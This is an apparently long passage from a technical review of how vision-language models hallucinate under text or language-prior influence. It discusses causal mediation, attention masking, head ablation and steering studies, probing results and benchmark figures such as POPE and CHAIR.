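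Researchers use the names of these effects inconsistently. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), "total indirect effect" comes from the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, and "natural direct effect" is Pearl's name for what they called the pure direct effect. In that work, "natural indirect effect" means the total indirect effect, whereas Niu and colleagues use it for the effect of the fused information when the question is absent.

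### Subtracting the direct effect

Niu and colleagues built the graph into their models. Each model had three branches, trained together, which scored a fixed list of answers from the question alone, the image alone and both. Since a network can't process a missing input, they replaced the output of any branch missing an input with a learned constant that was the same for every answer. At test time, the model chose the answer with the largest total indirect effect, which here also included the direct effect of the image.

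They tested the method on VQA-CP v2, where the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. This matters because models could do well on older datasets by guessing. On the first version of the VQA dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time, and "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right about 90%.

The accuracy of one base model, UpDn, shows where the improvement came from:

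| UpDn on VQA-CP v2 | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 37.7% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Trained with three branches, answers from the fused branch | 47.3% | 72.3% | 12.5% | 43.7% |
| Same training, answers by total indirect effect | 53.6% | 91.2% | 13.0% | 45.0% |

Training with the extra branches raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, and the subtraction raised it by 6.3, mainly on yes/no questions. On VQA v2, where the training and test answers are similar, the method left UpDn's accuracy at about 63.5%.

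The subtraction may have improved yes/no accuracy by pushing the model towards answers that were rare in training, which this test set rewards, rather than by making it use the image more. With another base model, S-MRL, yes/no accuracy was 91% on the test set but only 66% on held-out questions whose answers followed the training distribution. If the model had only stopped relying on its language prior, it should have done about equally well on both.

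The result also depends on the constants that the method uses to represent a missing input. When these followed each answer's frequency in the training data instead of being the same for every answer, S-MRL's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%, about what it was without the method. Contrastive decoding, used with current models, approximates the same subtraction by treating the scores from a run with a degraded image as the direct effect.

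### Estimating direct effects in current models

Current vision-language models have no question-only branch, so researchers have to estimate the direct effect in some other way. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, attribute hallucinations to text or visual input that affects the answer without passing through the fused representation. They define the direct effect of the text as:

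S(t, v, F(t, v)) − S(t*, v, F(t*, v))

Here t is the text, v is the image, F is the fused representation and t* is an altered text. The direct effect of vision has the same form, with an altered image in place of the altered text. A third effect, "cross-modality", compares a degraded image with no image while the text stays the same.

These are not natural direct effects by Pearl's definition, because altering the text also changes F, which is like letting the patients change how much aspirin they take. The difference therefore includes the text's entire effect, even its legitimate role in interpreting the image. To isolate the direct effect, F would have to be the same in both terms.

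In practice, Li, Qu and colleagues compare hidden states instead of answer scores. They use 50 examples from MSCOCO and make three comparisons:

- **Vision:** They cover random parts of each image several times, average the image encoder's vectors for the masked versions, and subtract this average from the vectors for the original.
- **Text:** They have a GPT model write a hallucinated version of each caption, then subtract its last-token hidden state from that of the true caption.
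- **Interaction:** They subtract the vectors for a missing image from those for a completely black one.

For each comparison, they use principal component analysis to reduce the 50 differences to one direction. They then steer the model by adding the vision direction to the image encoder's states and the other two directions to the language model's states.

None of these comparisons separates a shortcut from legitimate use of the same input. Masking an image removes evidence for the right answer along with any misleading cues. Comparing a true caption with a hallucinated one measures the effect of their different claims, not the effect of the question alone. Comparing a black image with a missing one mostly measures the effect of having a blank picture, because neither condition includes visual content that could interact with the text.

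It is also unclear whether the method moves hidden states towards intact images and true captions or away from them. The published version subtracts the masked and hallucinated states from the originals, while the March 2025 preprint subtracts the originals from the altered states. Both versions then add the resulting direction, and both report the same scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Principal component analysis leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, so the question can't be resolved from the formulas.

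The steering improves results. LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the adversarial split of POPE rose from 76.5% to 82.9%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 rose only from 80.6% to 81.5%, and its accuracy was slightly lower than with contrastive decoding (83.8% against 84.5%). On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions graded by GPT-4o-mini, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 65% to between 46% and 51%, depending on how many examples the directions came from. These gains don't confirm the causal explanation, because steering towards more accurate answers could produce them without removing any direct effect.

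### When one visible object suggests another

A model may report an object that isn't in a photo because something else in the photo usually appears with it. The misleading cue is in the image, though the error can look like a text shortcut. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so creates a misleading association between them. Here the confounder is the tendency of certain objects to appear together, which shapes both the images and the model's answers.

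The benchmark tests for such associations with photos in which image-editing software was used to replace one object with another that rarely appears in that setting. In one example, a bear replaces a person on skis. The model is asked whether the photo contains skis (present in both versions), a bear (only in the edited version), and a snowboard (in neither). The benchmark contains 1,387 edited images made from 757 originals.

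All nine models became worse at recognising the unchanged object, with drops ranging from 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 8.1 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also became better at rejecting absent objects, by 0.2 to 10.2 points, which makes sense if the original person had made them more likely to report a snowboard. They failed to recognise the new object in 7% to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

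The questions about skis and snowboards are worded the same in both versions, so the text alone can't explain these shifts. Poor editing might explain some of them, since replacing a skier can also damage the skis. Xu and colleagues removed poor images by hand and used software to check that the edited region looked like the new object, but the software didn't check the object that was supposed to stay the same.

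POPE's adversarial split doesn't separate associations of this kind from language priors. The question "Is there a traffic light in the image?" doesn't mention a bus, so a bus can suggest a traffic light only if the model has recognised the bus in the photo. The false alarms about workers near excavators also depended on what was in the image. Weakening the prompt's influence would leave the bus or the worker in view, so it might not prevent either error.

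### Three paths through a transformer

In *Intervene-All-Paths* (November 2025), Qian and colleagues use the transformer's connections to distinguish three paths: from the image to the input text, from the image to the output text, and from earlier text to the output text. Visual information can take the first path and then the third, reaching the answer through the question.

Their masking experiment, described earlier, stopped LLaVA-1.5's output tokens from attending to the image. They also ran the reverse test, in which the question tokens could not attend to the image but the output tokens could. They repeated both tests on Qwen-VL-Chat:

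| Blocked attention | LLaVA-1.5, POPE adversarial accuracy | Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE adversarial accuracy | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-I | Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 80.5% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| Output tokens to image | 79.7% | 80.9% | 32.4% | 48.0% |
| Question tokens to image | 48.9% | 50.6% | not reported | not reported |

The models did not need direct access to the image while answering yes/no questions, but their accuracy fell to chance when the question tokens had no access to it. Captions depended heavily on direct access. The small changes in POPE accuracy may partly be noise, because Qian and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.

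Osaka and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a more recent model. When it gave only a final answer to a counting question, blocking the answer's access to the image did not reduce accuracy, but blocking the question's access did. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the answer's access from its first token reduced accuracy. On computer-drawn scenes, the loss was about a third smaller if the blocking began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64.

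Question tokens can also carry image information for longer answers. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that a model's answers still reached an F1 of 0.4 when masking stopped the generated tokens from attending to the image. When the question tokens were masked from the image instead, the model failed completely, even though the generated tokens could still attend to it.

These experiments show which connections a model can do without, not which ones it normally uses, as the patching by Salazar and colleagues made clear. Information can also get around a block. When *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped the answer position from attending to the question, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content.

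### Scoring the attention heads

Qian and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible for each path. Their text-to-text score measures how much a head favours correct answers over wrong ones. They take the hidden state at the answer's position just before the head's layer, turn it directly into word probabilities, and then do the same after adding the head's output. The score is:

text-to-text score = average increase in log-probability of correct words − average increase for wrong words

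Suppose the correct answer to "Is there a traffic light in the image?" is "no". If a head raises the probability of "no" from 20% to 22% and that of "yes" from 50% to 60%, the two log-probabilities rise by about 0.10 and 0.18. The head's score is the first rise minus the second, about −0.09, so the head promotes the hallucination. For captions, Qian and colleagues compare words for absent objects with words for present ones.

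This score measures what the head adds to the answer, whether the head copied that information from text tokens or image tokens. So despite its name, the score doesn't show that the head used text. Even if the information was copied from text tokens, some of it may originally have come from the image.

The image-to-text score measures where a head attends when the prompt or the response first mentions an object. If the object is present, the score uses the head's total attention to the part of the image that contains it. If the object is absent, it uses the head's total attention to the whole image. The score is the average for present objects minus the average for absent ones. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the bus at the word "bus", but 10% to the image at the name of an absent object, would score 0.2. The score does not measure whether this attention changes the answer.

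For each example, the method can score every head in a single pass through the model, while ablation requires a separate pass for each head.

The text-to-text scores depended heavily on the answer format. In LLaVA-1.5, the ranking of heads on POPE's adversarial questions correlated at 0.82 with the ranking on its random questions, and at 0.84 with the ranking on yes/no questions about a different set of images. When Qian and colleagues made the POPE questions multiple-choice, the correlation fell to 0.12. In Qwen-VL-Chat, it was 0.05 for multiple choice and −0.01 for captions.

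They conclude that these heads help the model follow the required format. If so, a head with a low score on POPE may make the word "yes" more likely rather than encode particular false information about the image. The heads that attended most to the image also differed between the input text and the output text, so strengthening one group would not necessarily strengthen the other.

### Strengthening and silencing heads

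The intervention, called AllPath, scales the outputs of selected heads. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it zeroes the 20 heads with the lowest text-to-text scores and doubles the 20 with the highest text-to-text scores and the 10 with the highest image-to-text scores. For captions, it zeroes 40 heads and doubles up to 90. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads. Qian and colleagues chose the heads using images that were not in the test but questions in the same format, so using AllPath would require knowing what kind of answer the user wants.

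The results for LLaVA-1.5 include a comparison with PAI, an earlier method that strengthens attention to the image:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE adversarial accuracy | Multiple-choice adversarial accuracy | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 80.9% | 64.4% | 52.2% | 14.6% |
| PAI | 82.5% | 68.0% | 28.8% | 7.9% |
| AllPath | 82.8% | 69.7% | 26.6% | 7.2% |

AllPath did best on every measure, although its lead over PAI was sometimes small. In Qwen-VL-Chat, AllPath reduced CHAIR-I from 13.5% to 9.0% while the average caption length went from 98 to 91, so shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement. PAI reached 7.9%, but its captions averaged only 37. The heads chosen for POPE also helped with questions about colour, number and position in MME, another benchmark. LLaVA-1.5's total score on four MME categories rose from 540 to 600.

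Much of the improvement came from strengthening useful signals rather than from blocking a text shortcut. On POPE's random split, the full method raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.2%. Accuracy still reached 86.8% when the heads that promote wrong answers kept 80% of their output, but only 85.6% when the helpful heads were multiplied by 1.2 instead of 2. On the adversarial split, the same two variations gave 82.0% and 82.3%, so silencing the harmful heads and amplifying the helpful ones both mattered there.

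The benefit also varied in newer models. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 90.7% on the random split, but only from 85.6% to 85.7% on the adversarial split. AllPath helps less when neither kind of head has reliable information. In one failure, LLaVA-1.5 described two nonexistent bowls beside a blender. The image heads were not attending to the relevant area, and the text heads were attending to the word "blender". With AllPath, the model no longer mentioned bowls but described a cup that wasn't there.

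### Visual evidence in the question tokens

The causal graph separates the question from the fused representation, but in a transformer the same hidden state can contain both. By the time the model answers "What colour is the bus?", the state of the token "bus" may contain the meaning of the word, associations with yellow buses, and information from the photo that this bus is blue. Stopping the answer from attending to the question would block all three.

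Zhang and colleagues found that visual information reached the answer mainly through the question tokens. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had little direct effect on most tasks, while blocking the question tokens from attending to it lowered the probability of the model's answer. This route exists only when the image comes before the question.

How much visual evidence a cut would remove depends on the task and the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues patched Qwen3-VL-4B's question tokens, 91% of its answers about the relative positions of two objects in a natural photo followed the patched states, compared with 3% of its object names. For questions about an object's location in the picture, the figure was zero with simple drawings but 90% with photos. Giving the model a list of possible answers also made it rely more on the question tokens when naming objects.

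An intervention that weakens all text could damage answers about position while leaving object names intact. This risk applies to Causal Route Gating and other methods that weaken text inside attention heads.

One way to separate the words from the visual information they carry is to keep the wording the same and change only whether the question tokens can attend to the image. Osaka and colleagues tested this with questions about the colours of objects in real photos. Blocking the answer tokens' access to the image caused little loss of accuracy if the question tokens had been able to attend to it, but otherwise reduced accuracy from the first answer token. On the computer-drawn scenes, the effect of a later block still depended on whether the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, even when the opening words of the answer were identical.

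## Where the network settles a conflict between text and image

When text and image support different answers, where the network settles the conflict depends on the source of the text's answer. Attention heads that copy a false claim from the prompt are in the early and middle layers, while those that bring in stored knowledge are mostly in the second half of the network. When the model answers wrongly, a classifier can in many cases still read the correct visual fact from its hidden states, although this doesn't prove that the model could have used it.

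### Heads that copy false text

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues studied prompts that overstate how many objects an image contains. They first asked three models of about seven billion parameters (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) to count the objects, and kept the images that each model counted correctly. They then prompted the model to describe the objects, using a number one to five too high, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. Because the model had already counted three waterlilies, an inability to count is unlikely to explain why it would describe four.

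With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number and adopted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, they adopted the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the error made little difference; one answer, for example, described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine.

Weaker visual evidence probably explains part of the change. With a neutral question, the models gave the true count a high probability for up to four objects and a lower probability for five or more. Under the rule Barua and colleagues fitted, the image then contributes less, so the same false text has more influence. But across individual examples, these probabilities correlated only moderately with whether the model followed the prompt in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro (0.37 and 0.46), and hardly at all in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

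To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues ablated one head at a time by averaging its output over all positions, which removed any information specific to a token such as "4". They ranked the heads by how many answers changed from the prompt's number to the true one. Ablating the top head corrected 49% of the answers in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro. They then ablated the top heads together, using ten each in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro but only three in Qwen2-VL, where ablating ten almost never produced the true number. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

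| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the prompt's number, no ablation | 43% | 57% | 64% |
| Gives the prompt's number, random heads ablated | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Gives the prompt's number, selected heads ablated | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Gives the true number, no ablation | 46% | 38% | 31% |
| Gives the true number, selected heads ablated | 78% | 71% | 71% |

The effect clearly depends on which heads are ablated. Besides correcting some answers, the ablation raised the share that gave neither number from 5–12% to 19–26%.

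The same heads also affect colour, which is a stronger test because the experimenters had chosen them using counting prompts. With prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" for an image of a yellow one, ablation reduced the share of answers that repeated the wrong colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Again, some of the improvement came from answers that mentioned no colour, which made up 10% to 16% of answers after ablation and none before.

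Side effects were small on prompts without a false claim. POPE accuracy stayed the same or rose by one point. Changes on MM-Vet, a broad test that includes reading text and reasoning, ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.7. The models could also still copy text when told to. When the prompt told them to repeat a sentence if the image contained a certain object, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 96% and the other two models' accuracy didn't change.

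The most influential head in each model is in the first layer. That layer contains seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL, while Janus-Pro has three of its top ten in the first two layers. The rest are between layers 7 and 17, in models with 28 or 30 layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their top ten heads. This suggests that the copying comes from the language model rather than from how developers connected it to images.

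The heads' function is less clear. Their attention patterns show no consistent focus on the false number, and the top head in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to image tokens. The heads may pass the false number on to later layers, or the model may need them just to tell one number from another. In the second case, ablating them would leave the model unable to read the prompt's number, so it could rely only on the image. The sentence-repetition test doesn't rule this out, because it used object names, not numbers.

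In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found heads with a similar effect deeper in the network. They added misleading sentences to questions about medical images. For example, a chest X-ray shows signs of pneumonia, the text adds "no cough reported", and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. They patched each layer's output from a run without the misleading sentence into a run with it. In Hulu-Med-4B, a medical model with 36 layers, this reduced the sentence's effect most around layers 12 to 17. Within the layers where patching had the most effect, they looked for heads they could suppress to make the wrong answer less likely without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

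When the false sentence came before the question, suppressing six such heads reduced the rate at which Hulu-Med-4B followed it from 45% to 14%. With six random heads suppressed, the rate was 41%. When the sentence came immediately before the answer, suppressing the six heads reduced the rate only from 98% to 70%, and with random heads suppressed it was 99%. Text that close to the answer evidently influences it in other ways too.

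The two studies don't necessarily conflict about where copying happens. Zhu and colleagues searched only the band of layers where patching a whole layer had worked best, so they could not have found heads in the first layer. The tasks also differ. "Describe the 4 waterlilies" makes the false number part of the instruction, whereas a remark about a cough is evidence the model could ignore.

Early layers may also contribute to errors when the prompt makes no false claim. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added noise to the image tokens while five models answered POPE's adversarial questions, then restored the attention or feed-forward output of one layer at a time. The components that mattered more when a model wrongly answered "yes" were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network, while those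 that mattered more for correct answers were in the middle and later layers. Weakening the components associated with errors reduced the rate of false "yes" answers by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Weakening random components didn't reduce the false "yes" rate in any of the three models tested.

This is only indirect evidence about text, because the noise was in the image tokens and Xu and colleagues showed that one visible object can suggest another that is absent. Weakening the same parts reduced errors about attributes in only two of the five models, whereas the heads that copy numbers also copy colours, so the two mechanisms probably differ. Liu and colleagues also report that the parts supporting correct answers switch to supporting the wrong one when a model hallucinates. Their method makes this result likely, because restoring a part moves the noisy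 run back towards the model's original answer, which was wrong in these cases.

### Heads that bring in stored knowledge

A model can also answer from what it learned in training, and for some questions it should. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with two different questions. The correct answer is "blue" for "What color is this strawberry here?", which is about the image, but "red" for "What color is a strawberry usually?", which is about general knowledge. Answering "blue" to the second question means wrongly following the image, which is the reverse of a text shortcut.

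The models were right 86% to 96% of the time when the question was about the image or the object had its normal colour, but only 18% to 56% of the time when the question asked for the usual colour of a recoloured object. The rest of the analysis uses only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model.

Lietzow and colleagues patched activations at the last position in both directions between the two questions, keeping the image the same. They measured each patch by its effect on D, the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue":

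restoration = (D after patching − D before) / (D in the other run − D before)

Suppose D is 3 when the question asks for the usual colour and −2 when it asks about the image. If patching one head's output from the second run into the first lowers D from 3 to 2, the restoration is (2 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.2, which means the patch moves D a fifth of the way from its value for "red" to its value for "blue".

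Most heads had almost no effect. The 2.5% to 4.8% that stood out were mainly in the second half of the network, and most of them moved the answer towards that of the run they came from. Ablating this majority changed 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based answers from "red" to "blue", but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the visual answers from "blue" to "red". Ablating the few that moved the answer the other way changed at most 19% of either kind of answer.

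Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision is the default and that knowledge has to override it. This depends partly on how they searched. Changing only the question picks out heads that respond to the difference between "here" and "usually". They also ran a check in which the question stayed the same and the object's colour changed, which picks out heads that carry the visible colour. The results of ablating each group were quite different:

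| | Question changed: knowledge answers flipped | Question changed: visual answers flipped | Colour changed: knowledge answers flipped | Colour changed: visual answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85% | 1% | 1% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75% | 8% | 4% | 32% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 96% | 1% | 36% | 17% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 89% | 2% | 26% | 2% |

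In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads found by changing the colour affect visual answers but have almost no effect on knowledge-based ones. Visual answers therefore also depend on particular heads, though no ablation flipped more than 41% of those answers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) adds a further reason for doubt. In the model it tested, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to vision made captions worse, and ablating fifty produced captions that relied heavily on generic language priors.

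The heads that bring in knowledge seem to do two different jobs. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of their attention on the image is 19 to 24 percentage points larger when the question is about the image. In PaliGemma their attention hardly shifts, so the change must be in the content they copy. A few late heads in every model then add the answer word. Converting the difference in these heads' output between the two questions directly into word scores put the visible colour among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples.

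The same procedure found most of these heads again on images of odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, so they aren't specific to colour. Ablation on these images flipped 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

How early a model recognises what an image shows may affect whether its stored knowledge prevails over the prompt's text. When the text contradicts something the model has learned about a person or thing, it normally suppresses the stored answer. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) finds that this suppression is weaker when the person or thing is pictured instead of named. The proposed reason is that image tokens take many layers to become recognisable concepts, so the suppression comes too late. To test this, the experimenters copied the image tokens' hidden states from later layers into the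 first layer, which made the concept available from the start. Stored answers became much rarer, and when the copied states came from late enough layers, the rate fell nearly to that for named entities.

### Correct visual information behind wrong answers

A model that answers a question about an image from its language prior may still have the correct visual information. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using 493 recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and ten models with up to 72 billion parameters.

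Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of the seven smaller models. The classifiers detected the altered colour with an AUROC of at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and about 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was almost the same whether the model ended up favouring "blue" or "yellow", and changing the banana's colour altered the hidden states about as much in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models detect the blue but fail to act on it.

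This conclusion has some problems. The classifiers did not learn specific colour labels, so they may have detected something else that goes with recolouring. Also, not all of the "failures" seem to be wrong answers. A case counted as a failure if "yellow" had a higher final logit than "blue", which happened 42% of the time for InternVL2-8B, yet the model's accuracy was 84% on 293 of the same objects. Finally, the gap between the final logits predicted each model's success rate well, while the strength of the visual signal did not. But that gap was bound to predict success, because the final logits largely determine the answer.

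Visual details that are harder to make out are also harder to detect in the model's intermediate layers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) paired normal pictures with versions edited to change a count, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. They then trained a classifier at each layer to predict the true count. When the model answered with the familiar count, the classifier gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in about half of the cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 7-billion version. In the other cases, the model may have failed to detect the edit.

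Medical images are a clear exception to the idea that the correct answer is usually present inside the model. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) gave four models chest X-rays with written reports, some of them from a different patient, and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model ever answered that the image contradicted the report. A classifier on the models' hidden states distinguished matched from mismatched pairs with an AUROC of only about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

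Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether InternVL2-8B detects contradictions that it does not report. Steering the hidden states towards those of mismatched pairs never produced the answer "contradicts", though it raised "inconclusive" from 8.5% to 17%. When they removed the "inconclusive" option, the model answered "contradicts" for at most 3% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3% of the matched ones. They attribute this to uncertainty rather than to undisclosed detection of the contradictions. They did not check how well the models can read X-rays, so a lack of medical skill is another possible reason.

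Zhu and colleagues report a much higher figure for medical images. Their classifier detected conflicts between text and image with an AUROC above 0.97. It did so three to five layers before the layer where a second classifier best predicted whether the model would follow the text. However, the researchers wrote the misleading text, so the classifier could have learned to recognise such text without comparing it with the image. That shortcut was harder to learn in the study by Eldagla and colleagues, where every X-ray came with a real report.

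A correct visual fact is therefore often available inside the model when it is obvious, such as the colour of a whole banana. It is available about half the time when the fact is an extra leg, and perhaps rarely when seeing it requires a radiologist's expertise.

### When visual information reaches the answer

A visual fact that a classifier can read from the middle of the network may still have little influence on the output. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both looked for the layer at which such a fact starts to affect the output, and their results at first seem to conflict.

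Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the last position's hidden state at each layer into logits, as if the model stopped there. For the blue banana, "blue" overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. They then patched hidden states from about that layer of a run with a normal yellow banana into the run with the blue one. Patching only the last position changed the answer to "yellow" in 0% to 1% of cases, while patching every position did so in 60% to 84%. Most or all of this effect came from the image tokens, and patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of the answers.

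Although the last position already favours "blue" at that layer, later layers must collect the colour from the image tokens again. The experiment doesn't show where the conflict between image and knowledge gets settled, because putting a yellow banana's hidden states everywhere is much like giving the model a picture of a yellow banana, for which "yellow" is the right answer.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that patching the last position, a standard method for text-only models, doesn't work for vision-language models. But it does work in later layers. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a normal picture and replaced the last position's state with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this raised the logit of the edited count relative to the familiar one:

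| Replaced state in Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36 layers) | Average rise in logits |
|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.07 |
| After attention in layer 27 | 0.23 |
| After feed-forward in layer 27 | 0.22 |
| Final layer | 0.30 |

Most of the jump occurs in a single attention step, which can bring in information from other positions. In the same model, Lietzow and colleagues found nine heads that brought in knowledge, six of them in layers 26 to 28. A useful next test would be whether the same heads cause both effects.

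The figure for the final layer is also the full effect of the edit, because the final state at the last position determines the output. A rise of 0.30 multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by only about 1.35. The extra leg therefore has little influence at any depth, and most of that influence appears in the late jump.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely changes inside the model match changes in its output. For each pair of pictures, they computed how much the edit shifted a layer's classifier towards the new count, then used that shift to predict the change in the model's logits. The slope was 0.12 for the average over layers 12 to 23 and 0.88 for the average over layers 24 to 35. Some of this rise is inevitable, since states closer to the output predict it better. The depth at which the strong link began is more informative, and it ranged from 59% to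 77% of the way through the network in the three models tested.

Steering works best at a different layer from the one where the result becomes visible. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered hidden states from those of normal images towards those of recoloured ones. In InternVL2-8B, this raised accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow", but by up to 3.8 points at layer 3. The best gains for the other two models were 2.0 and 3.4 points. These gains are small. The largest, 3.8 points, is a net gain of 11 images out of 293. The steering was meant to get unusual colours right, so the gains don't show whether the steered models would still call a normal banana yellow.

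If the image has little influence on some answers, those answers should stay the same when it is badly degraded. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps until outlines disappeared. Between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, the relabelled version of POPE, overall accuracy dropped from 93% to 57%, but 93% of the answers that never changed were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on the image. The RePOPE result may have a simpler explanation, because a model that answers "no" whenever it can't make out an object will keep all its correct "no" answers as the blur increases.

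### Image or knowledge by default

The studies disagree most sharply about which source prevails when the image contradicts what the model has learned. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B show that this depends on the task. When Lietzow and colleagues asked it for the usual colour of recoloured objects, it was right only 18% of the time, and most of its errors came from reporting the colour in the picture. When Zhou and colleagues asked it to count legs and other parts in edited images, it gave the familiar number for 131 of the 138 objects it had counted correctly before the edit.

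The strength of the visual evidence can explain both results, which a fixed preference for one source cannot. Blue covers the whole strawberry, whereas a third leg is a small detail on an otherwise normal-looking animal. The findings on recoloured objects also fit this explanation. In the tests by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, answers followed the visible colour rather than the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases, and the "arbitration failures" they describe are the exceptions.

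The heads found by Lietzow and colleagues are not an obvious target for blocking language priors. All their ablations used pictures for which the model had already answered both questions correctly. They did not ablate the heads in cases where a model called a blue banana yellow, so it is unknown whether this would correct the answer. Ablating them would, however, damage answers to questions about what colour things usually are. The evidence for the prompt-copying heads is more direct, because Rudman and colleagues ablated them in cases where the model had answered wrongly, and most of the answers became correct.

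## How the model's own earlier words mislead it

A false statement in a model's own answer can mislead it much as a false prompt can. After inventing an object in one sentence, a model is more likely to mention related objects in the next. Experiments confirm this effect, but mistakes late in an answer also have other causes. Models that reason at length before answering attend less and less to the image, which harms their answers most when their earlier text is wrong.

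### From one wrong object to the next

Suppose a model describing a photo of a yellow bus on a street writes "A yellow bus is parked beside a bus stop," but the photo has no bus stop. The model may have picked "bus stop" by chance during sampling, or because its language prior links buses with bus stops.

The next sentence begins "Nearby there are several". To choose the next word, the last position collects information from the image tokens, which show trees, and from the generated text, which now includes "bus stop". People wait at bus stops, so the generated text raises the logit of "people". If "trees" had a logit of 2 without the false sentence, and "people" and "cars" each had 1, their probabilities would be about 58%, 21% and 21%. If "bus stop" then added 2 to the logit of "people" while the evidence from the image stayed the same, the probability of "people" would rise to about 67%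 and that of "trees" would fall to about 24%. Greedy decoding would then write "people", which would make "luggage" more likely later.

The same process helps when the earlier words are right. A model that has correctly written "bus stop" is more likely to mention the people who really are waiting there.

### Errors typical of a language model

Rohrbach and colleagues looked for this effect in 2018, in captioning models that wrote sentences of about nine words. They scored each hallucinated object in two ways:

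image consistency = P(object | image)

language consistency = 1 / (rank of the word given the preceding words)

The probability comes from a classifier that takes only the image as input, and the rank comes from a small language model, trained on captions, that takes only the preceding words. In the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the language model's top prediction for the last word is "fork", so the language consistency is 1. The classifier instead predicts a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

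They then removed components from a captioning model called TopDown. The full model hallucinated 7.5% of the objects it mentioned, compared with 9.5% without attention and 17.8% without the spatial map of image features. Errors were typical of the language model in the versions that hallucinated more, and of the image classifier in those that hallucinated less. One of the simpler versions made errors like the language model's early in training and like the classifier's later.

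This is a correlation across a handful of models. Removing the spatial map weakens the visual evidence, and under the rule Barua and colleagues fitted, more answers then follow the text even if the text's weight stays the same. One comparison also counts against the idea that models lose information about the image as they write. A version that received the image features at every word hallucinated in 25.7% of its captions, compared with 23.6% for a version that received them only at the start.

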